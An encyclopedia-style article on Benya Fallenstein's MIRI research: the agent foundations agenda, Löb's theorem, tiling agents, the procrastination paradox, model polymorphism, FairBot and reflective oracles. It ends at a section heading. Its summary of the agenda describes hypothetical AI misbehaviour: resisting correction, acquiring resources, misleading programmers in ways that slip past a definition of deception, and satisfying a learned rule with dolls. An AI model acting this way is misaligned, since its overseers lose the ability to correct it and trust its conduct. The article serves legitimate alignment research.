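# Benja (Benya) Fallenstein at MIRI: tiling agents, reflective oracles and the agent foundations agenda

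## Fallenstein's career at MIRI and the 2014 research agenda

Benya Fallenstein is a mathematician who studies how an artificial agent should reason about itself, the agents it builds and other agents as capable as itself. In this field, an agent is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Fallenstein signed her early papers "Benja", and most of her public work dates from 2013 to 2016. She joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2014, a year after it changed its name from the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI, she has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna.

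Fallenstein came to MIRI through its research workshops. She had attended four by the time MIRI (2014) announced her hiring on 13 March 2014, and had contributed to several results in "Friendly AI theory", MIRI's name at the time for the study of how to make a very capable AI safe and beneficial. The announcement also introduced Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer who was already writing several papers with her. Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's executive director, presented the two as full-time researchers in a short talk, which he posted as *One Medical Expansion of MIRI*, and dated the start of MIRI's Friendly AI team to March 2014.

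Outside funding followed in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced its grants in *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, counted Fallenstein's project among the 37 funded. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, lists her as primary investigator and the sum as $250,000. In her proposal, she compared her approach to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight. She planned to do similar work for AI by building toy models of agents that accept correction, finding formal foundations for agents that are part of the world they reason about, and working on cooperation between agents.

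### The 2014 agenda

The grant shares its title with *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the document that defined MIRI's research for the next few years. It listed the problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought mathematicians could usefully work on before anyone knew how to build an AI smarter than people. MIRI's *Our Team* page credits Soares as the primary author of most of the agenda, including this overview. Of the six supporting papers that MIRI announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), Fallenstein is listed first on one, which is about agents that reason about smarter agents.

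Soares and Fallenstein start by observing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable agent would therefore tend to acquire resources that people are using, and to resist attempts to change its goals, even without a human-like lust for power. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they split the task of building one into three parts.

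The first and longest part covers four topics related to reliability, or what it would take for an agent to pursue whatever goal it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined.

**World models.** Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. It receives one bit at a time from its environment, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, and gives more weight to simpler ones. This predictor is outside its environment, but a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it models. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a version of Solomonoff's problem for an agent inside its environment. They also wanted to know how such an agent can keep its goal when its model of the world changes. For example, its makers might give it the goal of making diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, the goal has no meaning until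 something identifies "atoms" in the new model.

One problem in decision theory is that there is no settled definition of what would happen if a deterministic program took an action other than the one it will in fact take. A program needs such a definition to choose the action with the best outcome. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the other program's move fixed and recommends defection. But the two programs must make the same move, so each would do better if it cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein then ask whether this reasoning still applies if the second program is a translation of the first into another programming language, or matches it only 98 percent of the time.

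**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Someone could know exactly how a machine drops a ball into one of two chutes and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no actual reasoner does. The agenda therefore called for sensible rules for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

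**Vingean reflection** is reasoning about a more capable agent whose actions one cannot predict. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter mind would do. An AI that builds a better AI faces the same difficulty, because if it could compute every move its successor would make, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. For agents that rely on proof, Löb's theorem makes that trust hard to justify. Fallenstein spent much of her effort on this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle.

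The second part of the agenda, error tolerance, assumes that the first version of any such system will contain mistakes. Its central problem is corrigibility, an agent's cooperation with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Simple fixes seem weak. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the agent a reason to find behaviour that misleads its programmers but falls outside the technical definition. An agent that is uncertain about its values and learns them from people will still protect its learning procedure, which may be faulty. Soares and Fallenstein also list the problem of motivating an agent to have little effect on the world. Such a goal is hard to state precisely, because the agent physically changes the world even when it stores information in its own memory, and anything it tells its programmers changes what they do next.

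The third part is about the goals themselves. An AI with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because its makers assumed "without doing anything bad" but didn't include it in the goal. Writing out everything people care about seems hopeless, so the agent would have to learn it, and it could learn the wrong rule. If a training set labels scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. An agent that learned this rule could satisfy it with animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted methods by which a system could detect the questions its training data leaves open and ask its operators about them. They also wanted ways to model the operators and extract their preferences from the model. They included the question of what a person should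 do when unsure what is right, which they classed as philosophy.

### Theory before engineering

Soares and Fallenstein knew that little on this list resembles ordinary AI engineering. Their argument for working this way begins with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have predicted this from a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A smarter system will find stranger shortcuts, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour in the world. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers also need to understand why the system should behave well.

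Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate such understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since neither player's next move follows by necessity from the position. Claude Shannon answered this in 1950 by describing an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to supply an equivalent ideal for intelligence in general.

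They restricted themselves to problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help safety more than capability. They also wanted problems that humans could not safely hand to an AI, since an AI with a motive to deceive its makers could not be trusted to design a way to remove that motive.

In 2014 the authors wrote that in safety-critical work "it is crucial that the theory come first". They renamed the 2016 version *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and softened this claim, saying that only "certain theoretical insights" had to come first. According to MIRI's *Revisions* page, the title changed because the institute by then had a second agenda, on machine learning, and needed to tell the two apart. This style of research has been called "agent foundations" ever since.

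A reader objected to the order of work almost immediately. Commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safe machine intelligence before the machines existed, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together. The reader added that, from experience, even a primitive prototype helps a great deal in thinking about safety. The agenda contains a partial answer. Methods with known flaws, such as the causal reasoning that fails in the prisoner's dilemma between copies of an agent, may be good enough to build a very powerful system. If so, practice would advance without producing the missing theory.

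That answer shows why theory might be needed, but it does not address a weakness in the chess analogy. Shannon's tree was useful because people wrote chess programs by hand and could design them to approximate it. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing its reasoning, and the procedure it ends up using need not approximate any ideal they had in mind.

### The Open Philanthropy review

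A similar worry cost MIRI most of a large grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five recent papers and results that MIRI had picked as noteworthy, two of which Fallenstein co-wrote. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) took part. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

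Reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover called HOL. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written the paper. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but it gave $500,000.

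The review is an imperfect measure of the whole programme. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample leaned towards newer staff, and it left out everything before 2015. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about them. Open Philanthropy called its judgement on relevance particularly tentative. The condition about deep learning covers the 20 years to 2036, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

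In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with critics that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based and that nobody was likely to prove strong claims about it. He wrote that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". To the objection that real systems will use rough heuristics instead of proofs, he replied that a heuristic which approximates an unworkable ideal will probably not work well either. He said the real disagreement was that he thought it much harder than the advisers did to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of powerful AI came first. Peer review of MIRI's theorems could not settle either question.

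In 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing formal accounts of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that it would be alarming to build advanced AI without some description of what the system was doing. But he could find no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real one, even though Solomonoff's predictor had existed for half a century. The reliability work had also won few strong advocates among AI researchers, he wrote, although some of the same people were interested in MIRI's ideas on corrigibility and values. He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. After accounting for other research on the problem, he estimated about a 10 percent chance that mature work on reliable agent design would significantly help to build aligned AI.

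Soares answered that basic theory is useful in machine learning, where researchers use probability theory to understand what a good method should be doing. He compared the danger to a choice made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor but was still a major source of security holes decades later. The example supports getting foundations right early, but it gives less support to the claim that MIRI had found the right ones, which Dewey doubted.

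Even so, Dewey thought 10 percent was high enough to justify continuing the work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance. It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Fallenstein was not an author of that work, but she co-wrote "Inductive Coherence", one of the two papers that Soares says led to it.

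### After 2016

By then Fallenstein had started other work, the predecessor of a new research programme that MIRI described in 2018. MIRI (2018) traced the programme to separate ideas from Fallenstein, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Soares wrote there that Fallenstein had begun the earlier work about three years before, so around 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would prove right.

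The researchers wanted a new basis for optimisation that people could inspect and direct from the outset. It would replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to reduce its error. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. MIRI kept the technical details private under a policy of not publishing by default, which is probably one reason so little of Fallenstein's public work dates from after 2016.

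Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's update (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some colleagues were still trying to rescue the project. Because the details are unpublished, outsiders cannot judge how much of the failure was due to Fallenstein's ideas.

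MIRI stopped hosting its older line of research in 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, the Agent Foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, was to leave at the end of June and continue independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It had turned to informing policymakers and the public, while still supporting some alignment research. One MIRI employee did not see the change as a judgment on the team's results, and wrote in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

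Fallenstein's own position outlasted these changes. MIRI's *Team* page still listed her under research in May 2026.

### The logic behind the work

Fallenstein's results on self-trust use a few ideas from mathematical logic. A **formal theory** is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers whose axioms include x + 0 = x for every number x.

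A statement is **provable** in a theory if it follows from the axioms by the rules in a finite number of steps. PA proves 2 + 2 = 4. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code any string as a number, so PA can also express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "P is provable". The claim □(2 + 2 = 4) is therefore a statement about numbers, and PA proves it too.

A theory is **consistent** if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and **sound** if it proves only true statements. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is unsound, because it proves the false axiom, but still consistent.

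**Diagonalisation** is the trick of building a sentence or program that refers to itself. A version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") shows that no program can correctly predict the output of every other program. If such a predictor existed, we could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then prints 0 if the prediction is 1 and prints 1 otherwise, which would make the prediction wrong. In arithmetic, the same trick gives, for any property that Peano arithmetic (PA) can express, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

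Kurt Gödel used it to prove his **second incompleteness theorem**, that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. PA, for example, cannot prove that PA is consistent. Adding that claim as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

**Löb's theorem**, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is the generalisation that matters most for Fallenstein. If PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then PA already proves P. The proof goes like this:

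1. By diagonalisation there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable as well, and so is □L, because PA can check any proof it has. Put together, these make P provable. PA can follow this argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption PA proves □P → P. Hence it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore proves □L, and with step 3 it proves P.

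Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

So PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" (□P → P) only when it can prove P itself. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that could reason, roughly, "this successor thinks as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too". To do so, an agent that works in PA would need □P → P for statements it has not yet proved, such as "the action my successor will choose is safe".

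## Approving a successor as capable as oneself

An agent that acts only on proof has a goal, expressed as a sentence G, and takes an action only after proving that the action will make G true. Its possible actions include building a successor and rewriting its own code. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls an agent design "tiling" if the agent can approve a successor that works the same way, without checking in advance everything the successor will do. The name refers to the repeating pattern formed as each generation approves one very like itself.

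In Vingean reflection, an agent can't check each action of a smarter successor, because nobody can list those actions beforehand. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* page gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. A tiling agent likewise has to rely on general statements, such as "every action my successor takes will serve G".

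Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple agent of this kind in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A clever component that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that it does at least as well as a default action, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes that the agent's formal theory proves only truths can conclude that the agent never does worse than the default. The difficulty arises because the agent needs to apply the same argument to its successor.

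### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that the agent and its successor both use a theory T, and write □ for "T proves". The agent tries to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
2. To conclude that b really does lead to G, the agent needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. It cannot predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this for every b the successor could take.
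4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if T already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor by this route only if it can already prove that every available action, including the foolish ones, leads to G. In the suggester design, T would have to prove that the successor's default is the worst of all its possible policies. Adding the missing step to T as an axiom for every statement would make T inconsistent, because T would then prove its own consistency.

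Fallenstein and Soares found the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so for all the machine can prove, its unchanged self might one day accept a faulty argument that happens to recommend the best possible action.

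The simplest workaround is for each agent to trust only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be a theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that say T₀ is sound, and T₂ be T₁ plus axioms that say T₁ is sound. Suppose an agent uses T₂ and its goal is that nobody ever overwrites a certain file. It can build a successor that uses T₁, because T₂ proves that whatever T₁ proves about the file is true. The successor can build a third agent that uses T₀. The third agent cannot justify building a fourth, because the series has no theory weaker than T₀. Similarly, an agent that starts with T₇ can be rewritten only seven times.

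One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers asked why MIRI did not settle for this and allow any finite number of generations. Soares replied that nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents. The researchers saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in existing models of reasoning, and a large starting number would hide the symptom without explaining it. The adviser also suggested a modular agent that improves one part of itself at a time. Soares said MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it did not help.

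### The procrastination paradox

The obvious alternative to a series of theories that counts down and runs out is an endless series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory would prove that the next one is sound. The first agent could then trust the second, the second could trust the third, and no generation would be the last.

The most direct definition takes each theory to be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the soundness of the next theory. This definition completely determines what each theory proves, even though it looks circular. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. Unfortunately, a series of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so every theory defined this way must be inconsistent.

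Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a more careful series whose theories are consistent but still unsound, as the **procrastination paradox** shows. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave it to its successor, which will face the same choice. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or find a proof that somebody presses it later. Either way somebody presses it, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

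Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proved with Fallenstein and Herreshoff that every such series fails. To turn the story into a proof, suppose agent n uses Tₙ and leaves the button alone exactly when Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it.

1. Inside Tₙ, consider agent n+1. If it presses the button, then an agent later than n presses it.
2. If agent n+1 leaves the button alone, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some still later agent presses it. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so some later agent does press it.
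3. Tₙ has now covered both cases and proved that an agent later than n presses the button. Agent n therefore leaves it alone.
4. This holds for every n. Nobody presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

The theories can still be consistent, because no finite stretch of waiting contradicts the claim that somebody will press the button later.

If every generation uses ZFC, an agent cannot prove that its successor will get the button pressed, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. Any way around the obstacle must therefore avoid the paradox by some other means.

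### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found an endless series that works for some goals. They asked for less trust. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, without proving that everything it says is true. The result is in Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, where the definition is

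Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

Con(Tₙ₊₁) is the statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, ψ(n) can be checked by decoding n. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so PA proves ψ(n) for each n, and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. This stops the series from collapsing as the direct definition did.

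To see why, imagine that ZFC is inconsistent and that the smallest number coding a contradiction is 1,000. Then ψ(1,000) is false, so the extra axiom of T₁₀₀₀ adds nothing and T₁₀₀₀ is equivalent to PA. T₉₉₉ is PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory in such a finite chain is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

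If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is then consistent in turn, because if T₁, for example, were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is consistent and that it isn't. All the added axioms are therefore true, and the whole series is sound.

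Consistency is enough when the goal has the form "never let X happen". Suppose the successor's theory proves that nobody will ever overwrite the file, but somebody does so at time t. In a world that a computer could simulate, a finite calculation shows what happened at time t, and the successor's theory can prove the result. The theory would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both that somebody overwrites the file and that nobody does. So an agent that knows the theory is consistent can trust a proof in that theory that nobody will ever overwrite the file.

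The argument fails for goals of the form "make X happen". If nobody ever presses the button, no finite calculation can show this, so a consistent theory can wrongly prove that somebody will. Fallenstein's theories are sound, so they prove no such falsehood, but an agent using Tₙ cannot prove this about Tₙ₊₁ from consistency alone.

Fallenstein and Soares later extended the method to agents that add up rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1 and counts half as much as the one before. Everything after the first eleven steps is worth at most 1/1024, out of a maximum of 2 for all time. A claim that one plan is at least as good as another becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time, with a known limit on what the rest can add. If such a claim were false, a single finite calculation could refute it, so consistency is enough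 again. The extension doesn't cover the button goal, because that agent does not care how long it waits.

Each theory in the series is slightly weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein showed that, by a standard measure of a theory's strength, all the theories beyond some point are equally strong. An agent that starts there can therefore have an unlimited line of successors of similar strength.

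### Model polymorphism

An agent that uses Fallenstein's series has to move to a new theory with every generation, but model polymorphism lets every generation require the same proof of the next. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar credit the idea to *Vingean Reflection*, a report by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI released in January 2015. Fallenstein and Kumar's contribution was to implement it in HOL, a family of programs that check mathematical proofs written in higher-order logic.

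Fallenstein and Kumar started with a principle of the form "if HOL proves P, then P is true". HOL cannot prove this about itself without help, so they used two copies of the logic. They worked in the outer HOL, which describes the inner HOL as a mathematical object. Kumar and others had already proved in the outer HOL that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that fits its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which each statement has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. If the inner HOL proves P, then P is true in that model, and therefore true outside it.

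To build the model, they assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining a smaller number of them. Set theorists often study such cardinals, but the usual axioms cannot prove that they exist. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory, and the new work derives the model of set theory from this simpler axiom.

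The principle works only once, because the inner HOL cannot use the outer HOL's assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar show why this matters with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If every update has to keep the same replacement mechanism, someone needs to verify that mechanism only once. But if an update may change the mechanism, the system has to rely on proofs about new versions that will themselves rely on proofs.

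The solution uses a countdown. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then Safe(t, v). Someone who assumes t + 1 such cardinals can trust that proof and conclude that v is safe for t updates, which makes the original system safe for t + 1 updates. Each update uses up one cardinal and one step of the countdown, so the new version can require the same kind of proof for its own replacement. The technique is called model polymorphism because the proof may use a different model of HOL for each value of t.

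The method still requires assuming at the start that t nested cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a much stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, is enough to build a model of HOL in which this holds. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. The countdown also limits the method to safety properties that break down into claims about finite numbers of updates, which excludes properties such as "Somebody eventually presses the button".

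The outside reviewer who praised the HOL paper for Open Philanthropy in 2016 also pointed out that the operating system was only an illustration. Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified any self-updating program, and the method might fail at scale in ways nobody could foresee. They also seemed not to have built a program inside HOL to check the proofs attached to updates, which any real use would require. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward.

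Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. Soares added that MIRI wanted to test the theory by implementing it in code, and to encourage people who verify software to make tools for self-modifying programs. It had no plan to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano, who had helped to find the consistency series, came to doubt that an AI would ever face the problem. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, he considers an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as people do. Such an agent could estimate how much good a successor would do, as it would any other quantity. He argues that if its estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight in its decisions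 without needing an axiom that its own reasoning is sound.

Christiano argues that people have no such axiom either. They trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be reliable, and an agent could treat its own judgment like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence, though new facts could outweigh it. This seems to make some paradoxes of self-reference less troubling. For example, an agent might consider the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 percent". If it discovers that it has assigned 49 percent, it can see that the sentence is true and raise its estimate, because the discovery outweighs its earlier judgment.

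Christiano thinks "tens" is a better estimate than billions for the number of times an AI would modify itself. Over billions of changes, even a tiny chance of error at each step would add up, which might make proof seem necessary. After ten improvements of 30 percent each, a system is more than 13 times as efficient and can redo the earlier design work. Older versions can also monitor newer ones. If the problem turns out to matter, he would hand it to an AI that reasons about as well as people do. He allows that reasoning about oneself might be a useful test case for theories of logical uncertainty, but says this did not seem to be MIRI's reason for studying it.

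One of Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed with Christiano but added that anyone who found the question clear-cut had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument. Soares accepted most of the objection. He too expected sound probabilistic reasoning to avoid the obstacle, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he replied that this was an intuition, and that MIRI wanted a precise account of reasoning that confirms it. Self-reference can defeat even methods that do not use logic, so he thought designers should know which methods are reliable.

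Some evidence supports his caution. Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had earlier designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox affected it in almost the same form. The informal story about the button doesn't depend on proof, only on an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, so using probabilities is not a solution by itself. Christiano's objection also depends on the agent treating its own conclusions as evidence that it can overrule, and his essay leaves open how an agent learns that a source deserves trust.

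### Tiling since 2016

In his reply, Soares cited logical induction as recent progress towards probabilistic reasoning that avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Logical induction did not quickly produce a tiling agent. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a June 2018 post, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", followed two months later by a "preliminary attempt" at probabilistic tiling.

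In MIRI's November 2018 account of its new research, Soares announced that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not putting much time into writing papers. The announcement does not describe the solution, so readers cannot tell from it which goals the solution covers or what it assumes.

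Demski returned to the question after leaving MIRI. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents do tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome, and study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Christiano's objection had given reason to expect positive results of this sort but had not supplied them.

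Some researchers still want programs to prove that their changes are safe. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin argues that advances in software verification and large language models make it worth returning to programs that inspect and modify themselves. She proposes that each modification carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. She suggests this could offer new ways to organise self-improving systems.

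## Reasoning about agents that reason about you

An agent also has to deal with agents it did not build, some of them as capable as itself and trying to predict it in turn. Fallenstein wanted a theory in which an agent treats these others as ordinary parts of its world. Classical game theory instead starts from a complete list of the players. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that players in the physical world are no more special than rocks or clouds.

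Matching Pennies shows why it is hard for agents to reason about each other. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins one if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If the matcher is going to choose heads, the opponent can work this out and choose tails. The matcher can work that out too and choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. Assuming tails leads to the same kind of contradiction, so the two programs can't both predict each other and act on their predictions.

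If each program runs the other's code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. A device that could determine whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because the players would then be programs that use the device, and the device cannot in general predict what such programs do.

### Cooperation by proof

Fallenstein had already co-written an answer for a different game in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. Earlier researchers had found a safe program for this game, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other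 defect.

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot. Two FairBots might seem likely to defect, each waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

1. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".
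2. PA can see from the code that if A is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, and that if B is provable, the first one does.
3. PA therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stopped an agent from approving its successor, here lets two FairBots cooperate. They cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often if they use different formal theories.

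FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

Attempts to define the best program of this kind ran into several obstacles. Proof-based reasoning also fails in Matching Pennies, because one player always gains by making the other's prediction false, so agents that can handle any game need some way to be unpredictable.

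### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O consists of a program M and a probability p, and asks roughly "does M return 1 with probability greater than p?" M may itself consult O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every program M that is certain to finish and return 0 or 1:

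- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O always answers 1, meaning yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O always answers 0, meaning no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This freedom resolves the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 more than half the time, the program returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. If the oracle answers 1 less than half the time, it should always have answered 1. The only consistent oracle answers 1 exactly half the time, so the program also returns 1 exactly half the time, and the two conditions then allow a random answer.

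### From individual choice to Nash equilibrium

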